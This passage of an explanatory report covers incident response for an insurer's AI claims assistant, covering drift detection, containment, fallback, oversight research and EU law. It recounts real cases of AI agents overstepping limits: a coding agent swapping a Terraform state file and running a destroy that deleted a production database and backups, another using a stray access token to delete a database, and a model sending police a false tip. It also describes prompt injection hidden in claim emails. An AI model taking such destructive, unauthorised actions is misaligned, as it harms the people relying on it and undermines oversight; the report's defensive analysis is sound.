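Some published containment steps do not suit hosted models. The coalition suggests lowering the temperature of a basic language model, but customers of several recent models cannot change that setting. Even if they could, a lower temperature would not help here if "refuse" had become the most likely label for the affected emails, because the assistant would choose it more often.

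Stopping an agent does not cancel the actions it has already started. *AI's kill switch*, an opinion article in Gulf News, gives the example of a payment instruction that an agent has passed to another system, which may still process it after the agent stops. If the insurer's assistant could make payments, the playbook would need the bank's telephone number as well as the steps for cancelling the assistant's access.

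### Evidence and the date of the change

Staff should save evidence before they change anything, since a new system prompt or a restored document can erase signs of the cause. The coalition stresses keeping the raw outputs, which staff may be unable to reproduce. For each email, the insurer needs the complete request, the model's name, the passages retrieved, the fraud score, the raw reply and the handler's final decision. The coalition also lists model weights as evidence, but the insurer cannot copy the weights of a hosted model.

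An agent's own explanation of what happened is weak evidence, because the model writes it after the event and it may be plausible but wrong. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a security vendor's co-founder advises relying instead on logs from the systems the agent acted on, stored where the agent cannot alter them.

The same article gives a reason to keep logs for months. It reports that one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days, and that OpenAI notified Australia of a breach 84 days after it happened. An organisation that deleted its logs after 30 days could not have investigated either incident. But claim emails contain personal data, so the insurer also needs to set a deletion date and limit who can read the logs.

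With its records intact, the insurer can date the change. It counts the refusals for each day, within each kind of claim, and finds about 400 a day until day 2 and about 600 from day 3. If each of 4,000 emails has a 10% chance of refusal, chance alone moves the daily total by about 19 in a typical day:

√(4,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 19

A jump of 200 is therefore unmistakable, and the insurer can be fairly sure it happened on day 3. The insurer would struggle to date a rise of 30 to within a few days, so it would have to start its review earlier to be safe.

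### Why rollback may be impossible

Engineers often respond to a bad software update by rolling back, which means restoring the previous version. The insurer can roll back the parts it owns, such as its system prompt and policy documents, if it has kept dated copies, but it cannot roll back the provider's model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, makes providers responsible for returning a model to a known-safe version, while organisations that use the model can disable their applications and contact the provider.

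The insurer may be able to request an older pinned version, if the provider has not retired it. That would help if a new version introduced the fault. If the fault is in the provider's serving software, the older version may run on the same software and have the same problem. The insurer would have to test the older version to find out.

### Switching to another model

A reserve model lets the insurer keep processing emails, but it can change what the labels mean. The insurer wrote and tested its instructions with the old model, and another model may interpret "missing receipt" or "late report" differently.

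Suppose the old assistant mislabelled 16 of the 400 probe emails before the fault. The reserve also mislabels 16, but only four are the same emails. Each system is then wrong on 12 emails that the other gets right, so at least 24 labels, or 6%, differ. If live emails resembled the probes, switching to the reserve would change at least 240 labels a day, more than the 200 that the fault changed. Half of those 240 changes would correct old errors, but the other half would be new errors, probably affecting different customers.

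The insurer should therefore test the reserve on the same probe set as the main assistant, and compare results for individual emails as well as totals. With a different set, the insurer could not tell whether a gap in scores came from the models or from the questions. The test also has to include the insurer's own instructions, documents and fraud-score tool, since a reserve that labels emails well might still call the tool incorrectly.

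A test from last year is little use if the provider has since changed the reserve. The insurer could run the probes on the reserve each month and again on the day of a switch. After switching, the insurer needs a new baseline, or its drift monitor will keep raising alarms about a deliberate change.

### How staff numbers limit a manual fallback

People can also take over the work, if there are enough of them. Covering for the assistant adds two minutes of work per email, which requires about 18 people on an ordinary day, and the insurer can move 20 from other duties. After a storm that brought 6,000 emails, the insurer would need 27 people, seven more than it can move. Staff who have not sorted emails unaided for a year may also take longer than two extra minutes per email.

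Narrow containment leaves far more people to correct past decisions. If the insurer hides only the "refuse" labels, handlers have to sort 600 emails a day from scratch, which takes three extra people and leaves 17 of the 20 for corrections. If the insurer withdraws the whole assistant, only two are left for corrections.

### Correcting past decisions

The assistant labelled 28,000 emails in the seven days from day 3 to day 9. The insurer cannot quickly review them all, so the playbook needs an order of priority.

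| Label on days 3 to 9 | Emails | Possible harm | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 4,200 | Customers wrongly go without money | Review every refusal that went out |
| Pay | 19,600 | The insurer loses money that it may not recover | Check a sample |
| Investigate | 4,200 | Valid claims wait longer | Check a sample |

The fault caused about 1,400 of the "refuse" labels (200 a day). According to the records, handlers changed 600 of the 4,200 labels and sent 3,600 refusals. If all 600 corrections caught errors due to the fault, about 800 customers have received a wrong refusal because of it. At 10 minutes each, reviewing the 3,600 refusals would take 600 hours, or 80 working days for one person. Seventeen people could finish in five working days, and two could finish in eight weeks.

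The reserve model can help staff decide which refusals to check first. Suppose it relabels the 3,600 refused emails and gives a different label to 1,000 of them, including 700 of the 800 wrong refusals. Seventeen people could check those 1,000 in about a day and a half and reach most of the affected customers. Staff should not let the reserve model decide the remaining 2,600 cases, because they include the other 100 wrong refusals.

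For the 23,800 emails with other labels, handlers could check a random sample of 400. If they find no wrong decisions, the insurer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 180 decisions in the whole group (0.75%) are wrong. Whether that is low enough depends on the harm those errors could cause. The insurer might accept 180 delayed claims but want to look further for large payments made in error.

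To correct a decision, the insurer has to update its database, reopen the claim, write to the customer and pay what it owes. It should also contact customers who have not complained, since some people accept a refusal without questioning it. Until the review ends, it should keep the week's decisions out of its fraud scorer's retraining data. Otherwise, the scorer could learn the assistant's mistakes and repeat them long after the assistant is working properly again.

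### Notification

The insurer would probably need to tell its staff first, so that handlers stop trusting the refusals, and then the model provider, which may already know the cause. Customers and regulators may have a legal right to be told. The Cloud Security Alliance notes that Article 73 of the EU's AI Act obliges providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, and that financial firms may have separate duties under DORA when an AI incident affects important processes. These duties depend on the country, the system and the harm, so the playbook should name a lawyer to call instead of stating which duties apply.

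### Conditions for return

The people under pressure to restart a system are poorly placed to set the standard it must meet. The insurer can avoid this by writing the conditions beforehand, for example:

- The cause is known and fixed, or the provider has given no explanation but results have been stable for two weeks.
- Errors on the probe set are back within their normal range, for Polish emails as well as overall.
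- For several days, the assistant has labelled live emails without handlers seeing the labels, and its labels agree with the handlers' decisions about as often as they used to.
- The head of claims has approved the restart.

Passing one test does not rule out an intermittent fault. If a fault affects one request in a thousand, 400 probes have a 67% chance of missing it (0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67). The coalition recommends restoring service in stages with closer monitoring. The insurer could send a tenth of its emails to the assistant at first, then half, and keep the fallback staff available until the last stage. If the old behaviour does not return, the insurer can rewrite its instructions, test the result as it would a new system and record a new baseline.

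### Published frameworks

No published framework seems to cover the insurer's case completely. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* set out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. Its title uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The document defines a control incident as significant uninstructed actions by an agent that compromise the operator's limits on it or oversight of it. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* contrasts this with a cyber incident, in which a system is the target rather than the source.

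An agent that made unauthorised payments could meet that definition, but a claims assistant that did its assigned task badly probably would not. The definition also excludes actions that result from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads. If a customer's email contained hidden instructions to approve the claim, the insurer would need its cyber-incident plan.

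The table compares four frameworks. The second is an information-sharing playbook that CISA (2025) wrote for its partnership with industry.

| Framework | Main readers | Use to the insurer | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | Security teams, engineers and managers | Roles, evidence, containment and recovery | Its response workflow has no step for reversing decisions |
| CISA | US agencies and their industry partners | How to share information about cyber incidents | It does not explain how to run a fallback |
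| Japan AI Safety Institute | Organisations that deploy AI | Reasons to contain the smallest unit and switch models | It leaves detailed procedures to later guides |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | Developers and testers of capable agents | Controls and shutdown for agents | Wrong answers to an assigned task are largely outside its scope |

The coalition's framework comes closest to a complete playbook. It lists model drift as an incident type, defined narrowly as a decline in accuracy when the data change, but all six of its sample playbooks cover attacks, such as poisoned training data. An insurer could reuse their structure but would have to write its own steps for drift.

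*SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, also finds existing measures fragmented. It recommends that plans combine evidence, manual fallback, vendor coordination and continuity of service, and treat prompts, retrieval sources and tool permissions as possible points of failure.

### An agent that deleted a production database

In February 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of DataTalks.Club, a platform for online courses. Its engineer, Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*. He was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a different website to Amazon's cloud service. The agent had recommended keeping the two sites separate, but he had put both under one setup in Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

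Terraform relies on a state file, which lists the resources it manages. Grigorev had changed computers and left the file on the old one, so Terraform treated the cloud account as empty and began to create duplicates of everything. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the process and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent worked, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current file with it, without Grigorev noticing. The agent then proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command as a cleaner way to remove the duplicates. This seemed reasonable to him, and he let the agent run it. But the state file now described the real course platform, so the command deleted the database, the servers and the network. The automatic backups disappeared too.

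Grigorev discovered the loss at about 11 pm, when he found the platform offline. It held two and a half years of homework, projects and scores, including one table with 1,943,200 rows. He paid for faster support, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and Amazon's staff found a backup that he could not see from his own account. They restored it about 24 hours after the deletion.

The account is unusually useful because Grigorev blames himself and describes each step. Fortune (2026) also traces the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The model had not drifted, but it had broad permissions and wrong information about which resources were real, and its supervisor approved a command without checking what it would delete.

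His fallback also depended on the thing that failed, since one command could delete both the database and its backups. He has since added protection against deletion and backups that Terraform doesn't control. Agents can no longer run Terraform commands, and he reviews every plan himself. Every night, an automatic process takes 20 to 30 minutes to build a new database from the latest backup and check that it can read the data, so he would now have a recent copy ready after a similar loss.

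A playbook alone would have been too slow in April 2026, when an agent took nine seconds to delete the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane spent the next day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data and made such deletions reversible for 48 hours, according to Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. When an agent can do damage in seconds, narrow permissions and a delay before deletion matter more than how quickly people respond.

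### Whether playbooks reduce harm

There is little direct evidence that AI failure playbooks shorten incidents or reduce harm. Organisations mostly test these plans in tabletop exercises, where participants talk through an imaginary incident. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two such exercises, which aimed to find better ways for companies and governments to share information. More than 50 AI experts attended the first, according to SecurityWeek. These details don't show whether teams with a playbook would limit harm better than teams without one.

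In-Q-Tel (2026), a technology investor that works with US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI system. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly tabletop exercises and practical drills that measure response times. These are sensible ways to find a missing telephone number or a disputed decision, but a discussion cannot show whether 18 people can sort 4,000 emails.

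The insurer could collect better evidence itself. One engineer could change the instructions in a test copy of the assistant so that it refused more claims, without telling the response team when. The insurer would then measure how long the team took to notice the change, stop the labels and identify the affected emails. It could also run the manual fallback for one real morning and count how many emails the staff finished. Repeating the drill after revising the playbook would show whether the times improved, though some of any improvement would come from practice.

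## Staff fluency and the human review of outputs

The insurer's playbook relies on people who can tell whether a label is right, both when sorting emails by hand and when correcting past refusals. Staff fluency is this ability as shown in their work. When the assistant wrongly labels an email "refuse", a fluent claims handler notices the mistake, corrects the label and reports it.

### What staff fluency is not

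Knowing about AI is not enough to review its outputs well. A handler who can explain tokens and temperature could still accept a wrong refusal, while a colleague who has never heard of either could notice that the assistant misread the date of a theft. Lee's *Own AI Securely with SANS*, a guide from a security training company, uses "AI fluency" for what boards and business leaders need to govern AI systems. That knowledge may help them choose and supervise an assistant, but it doesn't tell them whether their staff can catch its mistakes.

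Someone who writes good prompts may get better answers without being any better at judging them. The insurer's handlers write no prompts for the claims assistant, so a course in prompting would do little to improve their reviews.

"Fluency" can also describe a model's prose, which reads smoothly whether or not the content is right. In The Velocity Room's *"AI Drift" and the Illusion of Security*, the IT adviser Keith Townsend describes having a coding agent turn his notes into a presentation. It looked finished, but he was sure it contained a material mistake. He calls the misplaced trust such polish creates "AI drift" or "authority drift". Unlike semantic drift, which is a change in a system's outputs, this is a change in people's trust. Polished language may well make errors harder to see, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no study that tested this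 directly.

### What a reviewer needs

A capable employee can still miss errors in a badly designed job. To deal with a wrong refusal, a handler needs:

- knowledge of the subject, such as when the policy excuses a late report
- evidence beside the output, which here means the customer's email, the policy clause and the fraud score on the same screen as the label
- enough time to read that evidence
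- authority to reject the label without asking a manager
- a place to report the mistake.

Small details of the software can undermine human review. If accepting a label takes one click and changing it requires a written explanation, a busy claims handler has a reason to accept. If a handler corrects a label but has nowhere to report the mistake, that customer gets the right decision but nobody looks for similar mistakes in other claims. Handlers can reject individual labels, but the playbook lets only a few named people stop the assistant.

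Extra pay alone may not improve checking much. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checking AI answers could earn a bonus equal to their hourly rate if at least 80% of their ratings were accurate. The bonus did not raise accuracy overall. It seemed to help on harder items, but the statistical evidence was borderline (p = 0.049).

### Automation bias and loss of skill

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, when people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. A handler makes the first kind of error by sending a wrong refusal because of a "refuse" label, and the second by overlooking a forged receipt because the fraud score is low.

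The bias can be strong even among experts. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists read 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The suggestions did not come from a real product, so the results may not match those in a clinic.

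Accepting a correct suggestion is not automation bias, and too much doubt can also cause harm. Suppose the insurer's handlers review all 4,000 labels, of which 160 (4%) are wrong, and correct 60% of the wrong ones, removing 96 errors. If they also wrongly change 2% of the 3,840 correct labels, they add about 77 errors, so the review leaves only about 19 fewer errors. If they wrongly changed 3%, the review would add more errors than it removed.

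Loss of skill differs from automation bias: people get worse at a task because they no longer practise it. Automation bias can affect an expert on the first day with a new tool, but it stops mattering when someone switches the tool off, which is when lost skill becomes most visible. A handler who has confirmed labels for two years may sort emails slowly when the assistant fails, and a new recruit may never have learned to sort them. People may also not realise how little they have learned. *Trusting the Tool* cites research on office work in which fluent AI assistance made people feel they understood a great deal although they had learned the least.

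The insurer can check for lost skill by having each handler sort 20 emails a week without seeing the labels. At two extra minutes per email, this adds 40 minutes to each handler's week. If accuracy or speed falls over several months, the manual fallback is weaker than the playbook assumes.

### Experiments on people checking AI outputs

Most of the detailed experiments come from medicine, where researchers can compare decisions with a known diagnosis. Physicians and claims handlers do different work, but both have to decide whether to accept a plausible suggestion.

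#### Physicians with AI training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their outputs critically. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six suggestions.

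The physicians who received the planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their preferred diagnosis was wrong in 23.9% of cases, compared with 9.5% for the others. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The flawed suggestions therefore probably had a larger effect on those who read them than the averages indicate.

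Physicians in the trial were still vulnerable to wrong AI advice after 20 hours of training. The trial cannot show how much the training helped, because every participant had taken the course. It also cannot show whether flawed suggestions were worse than none, because no group worked without AI.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a change to the interface. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians received six cases with suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

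The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear which one helped. The rating was an average from three other language models. If those models shared ChatGPT's mistake on a case, physicians could see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. An insurer that copied the idea would need to test the lights on its own claims.

#### Citations that seem to support an answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering each question alone, they saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their error rate fell from 29.2% to 17.4%. They corrected 110 wrong answers with the AI's help, but also switched from a correct answer to a wrong one 23 times.

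Physicians' opinions of the citations were closely linked to whether they followed the AI. The table covers only cases in which either the physician or the AI was initially right, but not both.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support the AI | No source seemed to support the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: physician adopted the AI's answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
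| Physician right, AI wrong: physician kept the correct answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

The second row rests on only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign citations at random, so wrong answers with persuasive citations may have been harder to reject for other reasons. Still, the result is a useful warning for the insurer. Putting the policy clause beside each label lets handlers check the label, but a clause that only looks relevant could make them more likely to accept a wrong refusal.

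How common harm appears in the study also depends on the denominator. The 23 harmful changes were 3% of all 736 decisions, but in the 48 cases where the physician was right and the AI was wrong, physicians gave up the correct answer 17 times, or 35%.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which AI assistance made pathologists more accurate. They harmfully adopted a wrong AI output in only 12 observations, or 0.2% of the total. The improved accuracy is good evidence for using the tool, but the low rate of harm is weaker evidence that pathologists can catch its errors, because an accurate model gives them few errors to catch.

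#### Explanations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each from a short description and images. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

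Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. Those who saw a single diagnosis were 5.0 points more accurate, and those who saw a list of diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate, but neither difference was statistically significant. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the list followed its first suggestion 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The other two AI groups followed wrong diagnoses 25% to 31% of the time.

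Some of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning may have come from better advice rather than better checking. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave only a diagnosis. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured step-by-step reasoning. But Spitzer and colleagues found no significant advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, though this left fewer cases in which AI made much difference.

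Explanations can also lead people into error. In an experiment on tutoring decisions, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that people were more likely to make the wrong decision when a wrong AI suggestion came with written reasoning. Highlighting the relevant text had no significant effect. *Trusting the Tool* cites research that may help reconcile such results, in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the output was easy compared with doing the task alone. By that reasoning, "The customer reported the theft on day 45, and the limit is 30 days" is a helpful explanation because a handler can check both numbers in seconds, whereas "The circumstances do not meet the policy's requirements" gives the handler nothing specific to check.

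#### Office work and security operations

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested ways to make people think before accepting AI-generated plans and drafts. Participants who had to examine the plan's assumptions missed errors least often, while those who had to consider "what if" questions missed them most often. These two groups differed statistically significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from participants who got no prompt. The wording of a prompt therefore seems to matter, and one that sounds reasonable may not help.

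People can also decide before they see the AI's answer, which *Trusting the Tool* lists among the methods known to reduce over-reliance. This does not eliminate over-reliance, which still occurred among Chanda and colleagues' physicians, who also answered first. For the insurer, using this method on every email would take about 133 extra hours a day and remove most of the assistant's benefit. Using it only on the 400 emails that the assistant would refuse would take about 13 hours a day, or two people's work. The insurer would have to withhold all labels on those emails and on some others, or handlers would soon learn that an unlabelled email is a likely refusal.

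Evidence from security teams is thinner. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) reports interviews with 25 people who work in security operations centres, where analysts watch for attacks. Over-reliance on language models was a central concern. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research, calls human oversight "the most proposed and least evaluated component" of responsible AI in its field. The only directly relevant evidence it found was a test, with a sample of 10, in which expert reviewers judged fake threat reports to be genuine as often as real ones.

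### Catch rates and seeded errors

Experiments on other people's staff cannot tell the insurer how well its own staff review labels. Suppose a few senior employees recheck 200 of the 4,000 emails each day, with the assistant's labels on screen. This takes nearly seven hours at two minutes per email. If n is the number of emails checked, e the share with wrong labels, and c the catch rate, meaning the share of wrong labels that staff notice, then

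reports per day = n × e × c

With 4% of labels wrong, the reviewers see 8 wrong labels a day. If they catch 60% of them, they report 4.8 a day on average.

Now suppose the assistant drifts and its error rate doubles to 8%, while the catch rate halves to 30%. The reviewers see 16 wrong labels and report 4.8 of them (200 × 0.08 × 0.3), the same number as before, even though wrong labels across all 4,000 emails have risen from 160 to 320 a day. The two changes could easily happen together. New errors may look more plausible than the old ones, and a storm that brings unusual claims could also leave reviewers with less time for each email.

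The insurer can separate e from c by seeding, which means adding cases with errors that it already knows about. Each day, a supervisor could place five old emails with deliberately wrong labels among the 200. After 20 working days, the reviewers have seen 100 seeded errors. If they caught 60 in the first month and 30 in the second, the insurer can estimate the assistant's error rate in each:

| | First month | Second month |
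|---|---|---|
| Reports of real errors per day | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Seeded errors caught | 60 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| 95% confidence interval for the catch rate | 50% to 69% | 22% to 40% |
| Estimated error rate | 4.8 / (200 × 0.6) = 4% | 4.8 / (200 × 0.3) = 8% |

With only five seeded errors in total, the insurer could not tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 30% with any confidence. Results for one employee would be similarly unreliable, so managers should not rank or punish people over a few missed seeded errors.

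#### Making the test realistic

The estimate is accurate only if the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If the supervisor labels an obviously valid claim "refuse", almost everyone will notice, and the catch rate will look too high. Errors that reviewers caught in the past are also likely to be easier to spot than average. A better set would include mistakes that reviewers missed and that were discovered only when a customer appealed.

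Reviewers should know that the insurer uses seeded errors, but not which emails contain them. The software must remove each seeded email after the review, so that no customer receives a false refusal. A second person should check the reviewers' reports, since some will be mistaken. If reviewers wrongly object to 2% of the 192 correct labels, they will file nearly four false reports a day, compared with 4.8 real ones.

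*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) used a similar principle with 167 security analysts, who each sorted 25 emails. In some groups, an AI agent had already judged which emails were malicious. The agent missed one in five malicious emails, and one in five of its warnings was false. The researchers included these errors because they could not have measured the analysts' diligence without them. In normal use, the product closes emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see the attacks it misses. The insurer's reviewers would likewise never see wrong "pay" labels if they checked only emails labelled "refuse".

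#### Several checks in a row

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes seeding flaws across all the work of AI agents and measuring the share that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss. This can reveal gaps that don't show up when each check is tested separately, because the combined result also depends on how the checks are arranged. Suppose an AI judge flags 70% of the insurer's wrong labels, and staff recognise 60% of the errors they see. If staff see only flagged emails, the two checks together catch 42% of the errors (0.7 × 0.6). If staff check every email and their misses are independent of the judge's, the two catch 88%, since both miss only 12% (0.3 × 0.4).

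The paper also proposes measuring the time from an agent's action to an alarm, from the alarm to a review, and from the review to a remedy. At the insurer, a reviewer might catch a wrong refusal in an hour, but this helps the customer little if nobody reads the report for a week.

### Legal duties on literacy and human oversight

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act has imposed a duty on AI literacy since 2 February 2025. It applies to providers, which develop AI systems, and to deployers, which use them in their work, so it would cover the insurer's use of its claims assistant in the EU. The original text required both to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among their staff.

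An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 weakened the European Union's AI literacy duty. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), organisations must "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level. They must take account of their employees' knowledge and training, the setting in which they use the system, and the people it affects. The European Commission had proposed removing the obligation from companies entirely, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). National authorities gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that a country can start enforcement only once it has set up its authority.

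Articles 14 and 26 impose stricter duties, but only for systems the Act classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its outputs, override them and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The 2026 amendment left the wording of both articles unchanged but delayed their application.

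| Duty | Who must comply | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in developing AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since 27 July 2026 |
| Human oversight of stand-alone high-risk systems (Articles 14 and 26) | Providers and deployers respectively | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight of high-risk systems that are, or form part of, regulated products (Articles 14 and 26) | Providers and deployers respectively | 2 August 2028 |

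The insurer's claims assistant probably falls outside the high-risk rules. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance among the high-risk uses, but the assistant sorts claims for burst pipes and stolen bicycles. If the insurer began to use a model to price life insurance, Articles 14 and 26 could apply. A high-risk system already in use before December 2027 would come under the rules only if its design later changed significantly, though this exemption does not cover systems meant for public authorities to use.

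None of these articles sets a minimum share of errors that a human reviewer must catch. An organisation could train its staff and assign a qualified overseer, and still not know how many errors that person misses.

### Human checkpoints or fixed software checks

Some practitioners doubt that people can oversee AI systems once the volume of work is large. Townsend argues that AI cannot scale with a human in the loop and wants "deterministic code in the loop" instead, meaning fixed checks that always give the same result for the same input. An agent may propose a change, but the change must pass strict automated tests before it takes effect, and the process stops if no suitable test exists. One agent, for example, deleted PocketOS's database in nine seconds, which was too fast for human review.

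Lee takes a different view of security operations. His guide describes analysts who supervise groups of AI agents but remain "the human in the loop", who verifies findings and makes the strategic decisions. The case for human review is strongest where nobody can define a correct answer in advance. The insurer can program a check that no payment exceeds the policy limit, but it would struggle to program one for whether a customer took "reasonable care" of a bicycle, because that depends on the street, the lock and how long the customer was away.

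Even when a task needs judgement, a human reviewer may not improve the result. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a 2026 trial, physicians who worked with AI did better than those with conventional resources, but they did not clearly outperform the AI alone. These trials measured accuracy, and an organisation may have other reasons to keep a person involved, such as needing someone to explain a decision to a customer and take responsibility for it.

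A large advantage of fixed checks is that they can cover every case. Suppose 60 of the assistant's 160 daily errors break a rule that software can test, such as a refusal for late reporting when the dates show that the customer reported on time. A working check would catch all 60. Staff who recheck 200 of the 4,000 emails would see about three of these errors and catch about two. The other 100 errors would still need human judgement, and reviewers could spend all their time looking for errors like these.

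Software checks can also fail without anyone noticing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes an audit that stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report in the same project calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced results. If 10 of 100 checks stop and the other 90 pass, such a report shows 100%. The project's operator did not trust tests just because they passed, so the team recreated particular failures to confirm that the tests detected them. The insurer could do the same by regularly running its date check on a refusal with a known error. It would also have to update the check whenever the law changed, or the check could reject correct labels and approve wrong ones.

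## Whether drift monitoring belongs to security teams

Someone at the insurer has to run the probe sets and software checks and respond to any alarms. The security team is an obvious candidate because it already monitors the company's systems. In TechTarget's *Why AI forces security-first governance*, the consultant Liam Cleary argues that security teams can extend their existing work on access, monitoring and response to cover AI.

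The case for giving them drift monitoring has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Security protects the integrity of what an organisation relies on.
2. Changed outputs can damage that integrity without an intrusion.
3. When a monitor first detects a change, an accident, a provider's update and tampering can look alike.
4. Security teams should therefore watch for all three.

### Testing the argument

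Security does protect integrity, but security specialists usually take that to mean protection against unauthorised changes. Raunak and Cihon's *AI Incident Management* (2026), a set of slides for a NIST workshop, similarly defines AI cybersecurity incidents as occurring "without lawful authority", which excludes a provider's update to its own model. The argument that drift monitoring belongs to security teams depends on the everyday meaning of integrity, which is that people can rely on the system. That meaning is so broad that it would also make a badly worded policy document a security matter.

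Changed outputs can do damage without an intruder, as Anthropic's serving faults did in 2025. Cleary describes a hypothetical system that decides which customers to serve first. It passes its security reviews and has no outage, but some groups of customers gradually wait longer. He attributes this to the system adapting to customers' behaviour. The insurer's assistant would not drift that way, because its model does not learn from the emails it labels. Its drift would usually start with a change that somebody made, knowingly or not.

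Accidents, updates and tampering can look alike at first. Suppose the insurer's refusals rise from 400 to 600 overnight. The cause could be a serving fault, a new model behind an alias, or a former employee who edited the system prompt using a password that still worked. The insurer would see the same 600 valid labels in each case. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that the usual monitoring of networks, devices and accounts may not capture changes in a model's behaviour.

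If a change is in the insurer's own software, staff may be able to tell within an hour whether it was authorised by comparing the current system prompt with the last approved copy and looking up who edited it. Authorised and unauthorised changes on the provider's side are much harder to tell apart, because the provider holds the records. Outsiders knew that some of Grok's instructions had changed without authorisation in 2025 only because xAI announced it. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights, notice of incidents and commitments to supply evidence.

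Even if all three premises are true, they do not show that drift monitoring belongs to security teams. Someone should watch for all three causes, and security staff should hear about alarms while the evidence is fresh, but another team could do the monitoring. Similarly, a gap in a company's accounts can come from a typing error or theft, but accountants reconcile the accounts and call in investigators when they cannot explain a gap.

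Drift monitors are also poor at finding some attacks. Suppose a fraudster hides instructions in five claim emails a day, and the assistant labels all five "pay" instead of "investigate". The daily total of "pay" labels rises from 2,800 to 2,805, but chance alone moves it by about 29 in a typical day:

√(4,000 × 0.7 × 0.3) ≈ 29

No test of the totals would detect the fraud. The insurer would have to search the emails for hidden instructions, which suits security staff better than comparing refusal rates does.

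### Objections and replies

**Most drift is a quality problem.** Most documented changes in AI companies' products came from serving faults, training choices or product decisions. The unauthorised edits to Grok's instructions were exceptions, though companies may be more willing to disclose bugs than break-ins. Rao and colleagues list drift under functionality monitoring rather than security monitoring, but acknowledge that their categories overlap.

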